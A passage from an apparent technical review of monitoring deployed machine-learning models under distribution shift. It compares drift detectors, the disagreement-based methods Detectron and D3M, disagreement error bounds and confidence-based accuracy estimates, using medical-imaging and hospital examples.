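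These cases prove that an alarm can be harmless, but they don't show how often that happens in practice. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) followed models on three real datasets at IBM. The features and predictions drifted by statistically significant amounts, but the models' performance stayed stable, and the researchers found no link between drift and performance. When no window is harmful, every detector's precision is zero, however well it detects shifts. These datasets therefore can't show whether the same tests would have warned of a real loss.

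### Labelling the most unusual inputs

If an operator can obtain a few labels after an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a domain classifier and labelling the inputs that it most confidently assigns to the new data. If the deployed model is much less accurate on these inputs than on the reference data, the operator should treat the shift as harmful. The threshold for this drop in accuracy depends on how large a loss the operator can tolerate.

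The researchers report that this method distinguished harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments and needed labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. They acknowledge that having someone available to supply correct labels is a strong assumption.

However, the chosen inputs are not a random sample of the window. They are the inputs that have become much more common than they were in the reference data. If a share s of the window looks new, then

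average accuracy = s × accuracy on the new-looking inputs + (1 − s) × accuracy on the rest

and the method measures only the first of these accuracies. Suppose a new scanner supplies 10% of a hospital's images, and the model is 60% accurate on those and 95% on the others. Average accuracy is 91.5%, a loss of 3.5 points, which is within a tolerance of five. But the most unusual images all come from the new scanner, so the operator measures an accuracy of 60% and sees a loss of 35 points.

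The method can also miss a harmful shift if a harmless one is easier to detect. Suppose 30% of images now carry a printed logo that doesn't affect the model, while 20% are slightly blurred, which lowers the model's accuracy on them from 95% to 60%. Average accuracy falls by seven points. The domain classifier is most confident about the images with the logo, so the operator labels those and finds that the model is still 95% accurate.

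The small number of labels is also a problem. For a sample of 10,000 images, 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels means 10 to 100 labels. With ten, the measured accuracy can only change in steps of ten percentage points. A hundred are enough to recognise a collapse in accuracy, but not to rule out a loss of five points.

The most unusual inputs are still worth looking at, because they often show what has changed and whether the model fails on it. To estimate the average, the operator should also label a random sample of the remaining inputs and combine the two results with the formula above.

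### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

The most detailed comparison of alarms and performance on data from a working hospital system is by Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They used MMD to test for shift in the classifier's 14 outputs, in the codes from a pretrained autoencoder, and in the two together.

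To study the arrival of COVID-19, one study compared samples of 500 images from different months. The combined detector raised an alarm with some delay after the first wave began, and it also detected the end of the wave. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly flat throughout.

The measure of harm has gaps, so this shift may be less harmless than it looks. None of the 14 labels is COVID-19, so a classifier that could not recognise the disease would lose nothing by this measure as long as it still ranked patients correctly on the other findings. The AUROC also depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. If every patient's score fell by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a hospital that used a fixed cut-off would miss more ill patients. The researchers checked other measures, including precision, recall and the Brier score, which depends on the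 predicted probabilities, and all of them reacted less to the shifts than the detectors did. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its errors could also have changed during the pandemic.

Kore and colleagues then created shifts by drawing part of the new sample from only one group of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, they had to draw 40% of the new sample from men alone before the combined detector found a change in the sex ratio. If half of all patients are men, this raises their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, although the same number had been enough to detect the shift caused by the pandemic.

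The detector's sensitivity varied between patient groups. Drawing an extra 5% of the sample from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 the increase had to be 30%. One reason may be that young patients made up only 6% of the population, so an extra 5% nearly doubles their share. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detector was more sensitive to additional inpatients, who made up 57% of the population, than to additional outpatients, who made up 19%. The researchers point out that unequal sensitivity could be unfair. If the model becomes worse for a group whose growth is hard to detect, monitoring protects those patients less.

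Average AUROC also stayed stable under most of these shifts, but a shift can reduce accuracy for patients with one disease while barely changing the average. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for individual diseases moved more. With 14 findings, a fall of 14 points in one lowers the average by only one point, and a rise in another can cancel that change. An operator should choose the measure before seeing the results, because with 14 scores some will probably fall by chance. The researchers describe the scores for individual diseases as very noisy.

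The p-values were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so some alarms may be false. An alarm that follows the arrival of a new disease is unlikely to be due to chance, but a single p-value slightly below 0.05 in the other experiments is weak evidence.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. From the same results, an operator who mainly cares about average performance could conclude that a drift detector doesn't reliably show whether performance has changed.

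### What engineers report

In their 2026 paper, Leest and colleagues call the correlation between drift metrics and performance loss weak, based on two studies of practitioners. Both studies describe what engineers say about their work, and neither calculated a correlation.

For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed engineers who run machine-learning systems. The engineers commonly complained about alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately. One estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. Others said people silenced alerts because there were so many, which could hide real losses. One company was building another model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones.

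The 90% figure is one person's estimate, and an alert that needs no immediate action is not necessarily harmless. In addition, many of the alerts came from simple data checks, such as limits on a column's values, rather than two-sample tests.

The other study, *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), used seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, e-commerce and other industries. In five groups, participants had trouble telling technical faults from harmless changes, because the metrics rise and fall naturally. Two groups complained that extensive monitoring produces many alarms about changes with no effect on predictions or decisions. One team had reduced these alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values in a column and the distribution of predictions.

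Combining signals like this should raise precision, since a fault in a column the model ignores will not change the predictions. But it misses any harmful shift that leaves the predictions unchanged. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, cautions that a change in predictions does not by itself show that performance has fallen.

The size of a shift is not a reliable guide to lost accuracy either. Leest and colleagues (2026) note that a failed join can wipe out a whole group of columns and barely affect the model, while a short delay in updating one important column can seriously harm it.

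Responding to a harmless alarm can even make the model worse. A participant in the 2025 focus groups described a team that retrained its model on data that included a temporary event. The model adapted to the event, and its performance fell when the event ended.

### Scoring alarms by what retraining would gain

Many comparisons still count an alarm as correct whenever the experimenter introduced a shift. In one table in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), for example, a KS detector's detection rate rises from 30% to 90% as the shift quadruples in size, while an MMD detector's rate stays at zero. These figures show which detector is more sensitive, but not whether the model needed attention.

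Tziouvaras and colleagues used a score based on how much the model's F1 would rise if they retrained it on the new data. A correct alarm adds that gain to the score, and a missed shift subtracts it. A false alarm adds the gain minus a fixed amount, T. The result is usually negative because retraining achieves little when nothing has shifted. If T is 0.05, a correct alarm with a gain of 0.20 adds 0.20, while a false alarm with a gain of 0.01 subtracts 0.04. Missing a serious shift therefore lowers the score much more than one false alarm does.

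This score is useful to an operator whose only response is to retrain, but it measures the gain from retraining rather than the loss of accuracy. If a damaged lens removes the detail that separates two classes, accuracy falls and retraining recovers little of it. The operator should replace the lens, but an alarm that led to this would score close to zero.

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) also judges detectors by whether they call for retraining at the right time. On one of its two datasets, two new detectors reached F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.88 with no false alarms, while the best of the established methods reached 0.70. With no false alarms, those scores mean that the new detectors caught about 89% and 79% of the cases that called for retraining. An operator should not expect the same precision elsewhere, because precision depends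 on how many of the test cases called for retraining, and the researchers were testing their own detectors on wireless data.

None of these scores shows whether larger shifts come with larger losses of accuracy. The strong correlation in *TabMF* holds across different tasks, but an operator needs to know whether the score changes with one model's accuracy from week to week.

### Identifying the type of shift

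Knowing the type of shift can help an operator to judge whether an alarm means harm. The resampling method of Roschewitz and colleagues, described earlier, tells a change in prevalence from a change in the images themselves. (Their paper's definition of label shift keeps p(y | x) fixed, but resampling by class makes sense only if p(x | y) stays fixed, as in the definition used here.)

With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts on average, and 89% of shifts caused by a different mix of scanners or data sources. Combined changes in prevalence and images were harder to identify, and the results varied widely. With 1,000 images, the method identified all of these combined shifts in the retinal data when the image source had changed, but only about three-quarters of them in one of the X-ray datasets.

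An operator who correctly diagnoses prevalence shift can calculate its effect on accuracy. When prevalence doubles from 10% to 20%, the accuracy of the diagnostic classifier from earlier sections rises slightly, so the alarm is harmless by this measure. However, missed cases rise from 1% to 2% of all patients, so the choice of measure matters here too.

If the images have changed, the old sensitivity and specificity may no longer hold, and the operator needs new labels to find out. The right correction also depends on the type of shift. Recalibrating the classifier's outputs is often enough for a prevalence shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this can badly damage its calibration if the shift is actually caused by changes in the images.

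Their results do not include the loss of accuracy under each shift, so we don't know how many harmless alarms an operator could dismiss with this method, or how many harmful ones an operator would miss because of a wrong diagnosis.

### Alarms as a trigger for re-evaluation

Defenders of shift detectors can argue that an alarm is useful if it shows when the model's accuracy is worth measuring again, even if it doesn't prove harm. Kore and colleagues make this argument for hospitals where labels are late or expensive. A hospital can run a cheap detector continuously and pay specialists to label images only after an alarm.

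In the example at the start of this section, an operator who labels data after every alarm checks 66 of 100 windows and finds 18 of the 20 harmful ones. Checking 66 windows at random would find about 13, so the detector helps. If it flagged only 30% of harmless windows, the operator could find the same 18 by checking only 42.

Suppose a check always reveals whether a window is harmful. The check is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the damage it would prevent. That probability is 27% after an alarm and 6% after silence. The operator should therefore check every window if a check costs less than 6% of the damage, only windows with an alarm if it costs between 6% and 27%, and no windows if it costs more than 27%.

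Kore and colleagues also argue that alarms can be useful when a hospital already measures accuracy, because the measurement itself can go out of date. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for men and 80% for women, and the hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women, its usual mix of patients. The measured accuracy is 89%. If the mix shifts to 90% women, the true accuracy falls to 81%, but the monthly check still gives 89%. A shift alarm would prompt the hospital to update its sample. It can also prompt a check of a program that extracts labels from doctors' notes, because the program's errors may depend on the kind of patient.

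However, they accept that alarms add nothing to safety when reliable labels arrive promptly. The hospital can then see any loss of accuracy directly, and an alarm at most helps to explain it.

Alarms work as triggers only if someone investigates them. Some of the experienced engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed preferred to see every alert and filter them by judgment, because even a false positive told them something about the system. This takes practice, and at one company new engineers spent their first shifts watching others until they knew the patterns. Without that judgment, frequent harmless alarms make the harmful ones hard to find. In the example with 66 alarms, an engineer who investigates one in ten at random will find, on average, fewer than two of the 20 harmful windows.

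## Detectors that use disagreement between models

A two-sample test reacts to new kinds of input whether or not the model handles them well. Some detectors instead search for a second model that fits the reference data about as well as the deployed one but gives different answers on the new data. If they find one, the training data do not determine the right answers, and the deployed model's answers may be wrong.

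Suppose every ripe apple in the training data is large and red, and every unripe one is small and green. One classifier might sort by colour and another by size, and both would be right on all the training data. If a new orchard sends mostly large red apples, the two classifiers still agree, so a disagreement detector should not raise an alarm even though the mix has shifted. If the orchard sends small red apples, the classifiers disagree on every one, so one of them must be wrong each time, but it is impossible to tell which from the training data.

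A model can also be accurate on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained a small network on MNIST digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. It was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested between −5 and 85 degrees. A window of digits rotated by 50 degrees would set off most two-sample tests, although the network classifies them well.

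### Detectron: training models to contradict the original

Ginsberg and colleagues' detector, Detectron, starts with the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data and a window of n unlabelled inputs. It copies f and trains the copy, g, further with two aims: to predict the training labels correctly and to contradict f on the window. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over the training data + λ Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) over the window

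Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct label. The second loss, for N classes, is

ℓ̃ = −1/(N − 1) × Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except the one f predicts

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. This loss is lowest when g spreads its probability evenly over the other classes. With two classes, it amounts to training g on the opposite of f's answer. A simpler approach would be to reverse the sign of the usual loss, but the reward for contradicting f would then have no limit, which makes training unstable.

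The weight λ is 1/(n + 1). If each correct answer on the training data scores one point and each contradiction of f scores λ points, then contradicting f on all 50 inputs in a window scores 50/51 of a point, less than one correct training answer. The copy therefore cannot raise its score by losing accuracy on the training data to disagree more.

The full test has four steps:

1. Train up to five copies in turn, each only on the window inputs that no earlier copy has contradicted.
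2. Record φ, the share of the window that at least one copy contradicts.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on 100 random sets of n reference inputs that f did not train on.
4. Raise an alarm if φ for the window exceeds the 95% quantile of those 100 values.

The reference runs are essential because a large network can eventually learn to contradict f on any inputs. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate approached 100% on both shifted and unshifted images when training went on too long. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early if the copy's performance on validation data drops by more than 5%. The detector measures how much more easily the copies learn to disagree on the new data than on reference data.

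Detectron trains and tests its copies on the same inputs, so it can use the whole window for both. This doesn't inflate the false alarm rate, because the reference runs do the same. It needs up to 500 short training runs before deployment and up to five more for each window. A threshold based on 100 runs is also imprecise, for the reasons given in the section on statistical tests.

A second version of Detectron averages the class probabilities of f and its copies for each input, then computes the entropy of the average. This entropy is high when the models spread their probability over several classes. A KS test compares the entropies in the window with those from the reference runs, which also set the threshold. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend this version because it has a higher detection rate, although the disagreement rate is easier to interpret.

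They also found some evidence that disagreement is related to error. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, f's accuracy rose on the images that no copy had contradicted as they added copies, so the copies tended to contradict f on images it got wrong.

### D3M: sampling answers instead of retraining

Detectron needs the training data wherever it runs, and providing them may be impossible if they contain patient records. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, uses the training data only before deployment.

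The last layer of a classifier normally uses one fixed set of weights to turn features into a score for each class. D3M uses a layer that learns a probability distribution over these weights, so each input has a range of plausible scores. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability. To use D3M, an operator who already has a classifier must train a new last layer for it.

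For a batch of m inputs, D3M draws a set of scores for each input, converts them to class probabilities and draws a class at random from those. It then computes the share of inputs whose drawn class differs from the deployed model's prediction. D3M repeats this 5,000 times and keeps the highest share:

φ = max over draws k of (1/m) × number of inputs where draw k differs from the prediction

Before deployment, it computes φ for 1,000 batches of held-out reference data. In deployment, it computes φ for each new window, using the same batch size, and raises an alarm if φ reaches the 1 − α quantile of the reference values, where α is the significance level. The procedure requires only ordinary predictions and random draws.

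The paper describes D3M as drawing the scores for each input independently. One draw is therefore a set of noisy answers, not the predictions of an alternative model that applies one consistent rule to every input. If each of 50 inputs has a 10% chance of drawing a different class, the highest of 5,000 disagreement rates will typically be about 28%. If the chance is 20%, it will be about 42%. In practice, φ mainly reflects how unsure the model is about the inputs in the window, so D3M is much like a test on the model's confidence and will not raise an alarm when the model is confidently wrong.

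Nguyen and colleagues chose to draw classes at random because sampled scores alone mostly gave the same answer as the average. They can also divide the scores by a temperature, and a temperature above one makes the draws more varied. They warn that raising the temperature can make D3M detect every shift but also raise an alarm on every unshifted window.

### Detecting a shift with 10 to 50 inputs

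Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with Detectron and other detectors on CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17 and heart-disease data. The heart-disease classifier was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The table gives detection rates for windows of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, and also includes the entropy version of Detectron, which they left out.

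| Detector | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17: 10 | 20 | 50 | Heart disease: 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| D3M | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
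| Domain classifier | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Learned-kernel MMD | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| BBSDs | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Detectron and D3M detected the shift far more often than the two-sample tests on the smallest windows of tissue images. With ten images from the new hospital, Detectron detected it 97% of the time and D3M 89%, compared with 42% for the learned kernel and 16% for BBSDs. The learned kernel and the domain classifier have to learn what is new from a few inputs, while Detectron and D3M start with a model already trained on the task. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that earlier tests of the learned kernel had used at least 200 samples.

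Comparing Detectron with the deep ensemble shows the effect of deliberately training models to disagree. The ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, but not trained to disagree. With 10 or 20 of the photographs, it did almost as well as Detectron, but with 10 tissue images it detected only 14% of shifts.

However, D3M had a more lenient threshold than the other detectors. Nguyen and colleagues set the false alarm rate at 10%, but their figures for the other detectors are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues had published for tests at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate, which an operator can't do without examples of the coming shift, and left out training runs with a false alarm rate above 10%.

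These choices favour D3M, but with 50 inputs it beat Detectron's disagreement version only on the tissue images and never beat the entropy version. Its main advantage is that it needs neither the training data nor retraining in deployment.

D3M's results also varied widely between training runs when the windows were small. On windows of 50 heart patients, its detection rate averaged 0.69 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. An operator who trains D3M once could easily get a monitor that misses most such windows. With 200 patients, the average rose to 0.99 and the standard deviation fell to 0.01.

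All three shifts in the table are harmful. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% on Camelyon17. On the heart data, the AUROC of their main model fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The table includes no harmless shifts, so it can't show whether disagreement detectors ignore them, which is the detectors' main claimed advantage.

The D3M paper did not test Detectron independently on these datasets either, because it reused the published figures and shares an author, Rahul Krishnan, with the Detectron paper.

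### A harmless and a harmful shift in hospital data

Nguyen and colleagues tested selectivity on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model used about 900 features, including laboratory results from the first 48 hours, to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Each window held 200 patients. The figures give the significance level as 5%, although the text gives 10% for all experiments.

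To study a shift over time, the model was trained on patients admitted before mid-2017 and tested on successive half-years from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell. D3M's alarm rate stayed low, while other detectors raised more alarms on the same data. The shift was therefore detectable, so D3M's low alarm rate was not simply due to a lack of shift.

In a test of D3M on a shift in age, a model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and between 20% and 100% of the test patients were replaced with people over 85. The model's performance fell further as the share of older patients grew. D3M raised alarms, but so did every other method. The shift was large, since 7.8% of the older patients died within 14 days, compared with 0.8% of the younger ones.

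This is the most relevant evidence that a disagreement detector can ignore a harmless shift and still react to a harmful one. But it comes from the method's developers and covers only one shift of each kind. It also doesn't include the hardest case for D3M, a harmless shift that brings in many patients for whom the model's predictions are uncertain but usually right. Predictions for many older patients, for example, can be uncertain simply because their outcomes are harder to predict.

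### What the guarantees assume

For two-class tasks, Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised D3M that searches a whole family of models, such as all linear classifiers, instead of drawing noisy answers. A rival is any model in the family whose error rate on the source distribution is no higher than the deployed model's. Let D_p be the highest rate at which any rival disagrees with the deployed model on source data, and D_q the highest rate on target data. The idealised detector tests whether D_q exceeds D_p.

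The theory assumes that only the inputs shift and that the true labelling rule belongs to the model family. The true rule then counts as a rival, because its error rate is zero. It disagrees with the deployed model exactly where that model is wrong, so the deployed model's error rate on the target data cannot exceed D_q. Two models with error rates of at most e can disagree at most 2e of the time, so D_p cannot exceed 2e.

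A shift that more than doubles the error rate must therefore make D_q larger than D_p, and the idealised detector will catch it given enough data. The shift in Camelyon17 met this condition, raising the error rate from 7% to 19%.

A smaller loss of accuracy can go undetected. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time on source data, and some rival disagrees with it 20% of the time there. On the target data the model is wrong 15% of the time, but no rival disagrees with it more than 18% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate, even with unlimited data. They recommend starting with an accurate model, because a low e limits how much the rivals can disagree with it on the source data.

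The guarantee against false alarms covers shifts in which no rival disagrees with the model more than before. But a shift can increase disagreement without making the model less accurate. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a rise in disagreement between the deployed model and a rival implies lost accuracy if the rise is at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

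That condition appears impossible to meet. The total variation distance is the most that the probability of any event can change, so the probability that these two models disagree can't rise by more than κ. That is less than 2(κ + ε) whenever the inputs have shifted. The theory therefore doesn't show that an alarm means lost accuracy.

Ginsberg and colleagues don't prove that more disagreement means lower accuracy either. They define a shift as harmful if several models that do well on the source data disagree more often on the new data, so disagreement and harm are linked by definition. They prove that a large enough increase in disagreement on unseen inputs means the input distribution has changed, and they use experiments to link disagreement to accuracy.

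### Agreement on wrong answers, and disagreement with right ones

Disagreement between models can mislead in either direction. Suppose a program flags patients with dangerous potassium levels. Levels from 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre are healthy, and lower or higher ones are dangerous, but no patient in the training data had a level above 4.5.

Suppose the model family contains only rules with a single cut-off. The program learns to flag potassium levels below 3.5, which is right for every reference patient. Then a kidney clinic sends patients with levels above 6. Any cut-off that fits the training data lies near 3.5, so every rival model also calls these patients healthy. Because the models agree, a disagreement detector raises no alarm, even though accuracy on the new patients falls to zero. A two-sample test on the potassium levels would easily detect this shift.

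The true rule has two cut-offs, so the assumption that it belongs to the model family is false. Ginsberg and colleagues describe this limitation with a similar example, in which the model family contains only straight lines but the true boundary is curved. They expect the limitation to matter little in practice because a model that is too simple will usually do badly on reference data too, so nobody will deploy it. In the potassium example, however, the problem does not show up in the reference data.

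Now suppose the family also allows rules with two cut-offs. A rival that flags levels below 3.5 or above 4.5 fits the training data perfectly and disagrees with the program on every kidney patient, so the detector catches the shift. But if the new patients instead have levels between 4.5 and 5.0, they are healthy, and the program classifies them as healthy. The same rival flags them all, so disagreement reaches 100% and sets off an alarm, although accuracy is also 100%. Both assumptions of the theory hold in this case. The alarm correctly shows that the training data do not determine whether these patients are ill, but it does not show that the program misclassified them.

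Ginsberg and colleagues note that a detector will class more shifts as harmful when it uses a more flexible model family. An operator can't avoid this by choosing a model family exactly as complex as the true rule, because nobody knows how complex that rule is.

Like any detector that uses only inputs, a disagreement detector also misses pure concept shift.

Needless alarms can also do harm. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of a model that passes Detectron's test for two new hospitals but fails it for a third, whose patients may then receive worse care.

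### Bounding the error instead of raising an alarm

Disagreement can also give an upper limit on the model's error rate. The method of Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, is called DIS². It trains one rival, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on source data and disagree with it on target data. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two rates:

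Δ = disagreement on target data − disagreement on source data

If the critic were the true labelling rule, Δ would be exactly the rise in the model's error rate. The true rule is unknown, but nobody chose it to make this particular model look bad. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that its discrepancy is no larger than that of a critic trained for the purpose. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

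target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target inputs used to measure the first two terms. The square root allows for chance variation.

Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. The first two terms of the bound give 8% + (25% − 3%) = 30%. With 10,000 inputs on each side and δ = 0.01, the square-root term adds 3.4 percentage points. With 1,000 on each side, it adds 10.7. With a target window of 68, the size of the smallest test sets in the study, it adds at least 18. The bound is therefore little use for the small windows on which Detectron does well.

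Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on eleven collections of images. Their critics were linear classifiers that used either the deployed network's inner features or only its raw class scores. In the table, coverage is the share of shifts in which the true error rate did not exceed the predicted one, and the gap is the average distance between the two in percentage points. The last row shows an earlier method, covered in the next section, that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence.

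| Method | Coverage, ordinary training | Gap | Coverage, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIS², critic on features | 100% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| DIS², critic on class scores | 99% | 15 | 75% | 9 |
| The same without the square root | 76% | 8 | 42% | 6 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30% | 7 | 18% | 8 |

With ordinary training, the bound on class scores failed for about 1% of shifts. The confidence-based estimate was closer to the true error rate on average, but it was too low in 70% of cases. An operator who cares more about not overrating a model than about getting an accurate figure would prefer the bound.

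Domain-adversarial training adjusts the network until a domain classifier can no longer tell source features from target features. This also keeps a critic from finding much disagreement even when the model is wrong, so low disagreement is not evidence of accuracy here, as in the potassium example. As Rosenfeld and Garg predicted, the bound on class scores became less reliable for these networks and failed for 25% of shifts.

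Rosenfeld and Garg note that their bound is only "almost" provable because, apart from chance variation, its assumption is equivalent to its conclusion. They see an advantage in an assumption that readers can judge, which is that the true rule makes the model look no worse than the critic does. Their experiments support the assumption for images, but an operator without labels cannot verify it for a new shift.

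An operator could turn the bound into a detector by raising an alarm whenever it exceeds the source error plus the tolerance. But a high upper bound doesn't show that the error is high. Suppose a harmless shift leaves the error rate at 8% and the bound overstates it by 15 points, the average gap for class scores. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm threshold is 13%, so the bound of 23% sets off a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues criticise such bounds for this reason. A low bound is more useful. If it is 12%, the operator has grounds to keep the model in use, provided the assumption about the critic holds.

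## Estimating accuracy with no labels or a few

A shift detector produces a p-value or a distance, and an operator cannot use either to check whether accuracy has dropped by more than a tolerable amount, such as five points. Some methods instead estimate the model's current accuracy from labelled reference data and unlabelled new inputs. They give a best estimate, rather than a worst case like the bounds from disagreement. Each relies on an assumption about how labels relate to inputs in the new data, and its estimate can be badly wrong when that assumption fails.

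### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the highest of its class probabilities. The classifier is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. The average confidence over a window of m inputs is then an estimate of accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (1/m) Σ max_c f_c(x)

where f_c(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c.

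Many neural networks are overconfident, so this estimate is often too high. Difference of confidence (DoC), in its simplest form, starts from the known accuracy on the reference data and adds the change in average confidence. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, replaces the average with a count. It takes a score s(x), such as the confidence, and chooses a cut-off t on the reference data so that

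share of reference inputs with s(x) < t = error rate on the reference data

The estimated error rate in deployment is the share of new inputs with s(x) < t.

Suppose a classifier gets two of ten reference inputs wrong, although its average confidence across all ten is 87%. Two of the confidences, not necessarily those for the wrong answers, are below 0.75, so ATC sets its cut-off there. In the new window, average confidence falls to 80%, and three of ten confidences are below 0.75. The estimated accuracy is 80% from average confidence, 73% from DoC and 70% from ATC.

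A classifier that is calibrated on the reference data can be miscalibrated on new data, even under pure covariate shift. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident on every image, and is right on 90% of daytime images and 70% of night images. If the reference data contain equal numbers of each, the classifier is calibrated on them. If all the new images are taken at night, it is right 70% of the time but still 80% confident. None of the three methods can detect this loss, because the confidences have not changed.

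Label shift also breaks calibration. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained at a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate and then used at one with a 20% rate. If septic patients look the same in both hospitals, a given patient's odds of sepsis rise by a factor of 2.25. A predicted risk of 10% should then be 20%, and a predicted risk of 50% should be 69%. The model may still rank patients correctly. The review cites a study in which seven models for acute kidney injury kept a stable ranking ability over nine years while their calibration deteriorated.

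Under concept shift, the model can remain confident in answers that have become wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists this as the problem that confidence-based monitoring misses, and notes that checking calibration requires occasional labels.

Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on images and text. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, with each classifier recalibrated on source data. ATC here uses the entropy of the class probabilities as its score.

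| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same kinds in each class | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds in each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

Recalibration mattered most for average confidence. Without it, the error on the natural ImageNet shifts was 18.1 points instead of 6.0.

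ATC was the most accurate estimator in every row, but its error of 11.4 points on new kinds of living things is too large to check a tolerance of five points. Learning from labelled examples of other shifts didn't solve this problem. Fitting a regression from DoC's estimates to true accuracy on shifts among familiar kinds reduced DoC's error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC without a regression was off by 10.2 points in that comparison.

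Garg and colleagues analyse a simple case in which ATC works exactly. The classifier uses one feature that always predicts the label, such as an animal's shape, and another that usually agrees with the label, such as the background. It makes errors and has low confidence only on images where the two features conflict, so if those images become twice as common, the error rate and the share of low-confidence predictions both double. But if the reliable feature also becomes weaker in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy. ATC, which is a confidence-based method, also often underestimated the error rate in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments.

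### Weighting labelled reference cases

Importance weighting uses the classifier's known successes and failures on the reference data, but counts each input according to how common it has become:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ w(x) × [1 if the classifier was right on x, 0 if wrong]

In case B from the first section, the small group's share rose from 5% to 15%, so each of its members gets a weight of 3. Each member of the large group gets a weight of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The weighted accuracy is 89%, which is correct. With many columns, the operator can estimate the weights from a domain classifier's probabilities, using the likelihood-ratio formula from the section on statistical tests.

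This method assumes covariate shift. Under label shift, the weights should be q(y)/p(y), the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. In the spam filter example, weighting by input gives an estimated accuracy of just under 78%, while weighting by class gives 86%. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a family of shifts that allows for both kinds of change, but estimating accuracy under it also requires assumptions.

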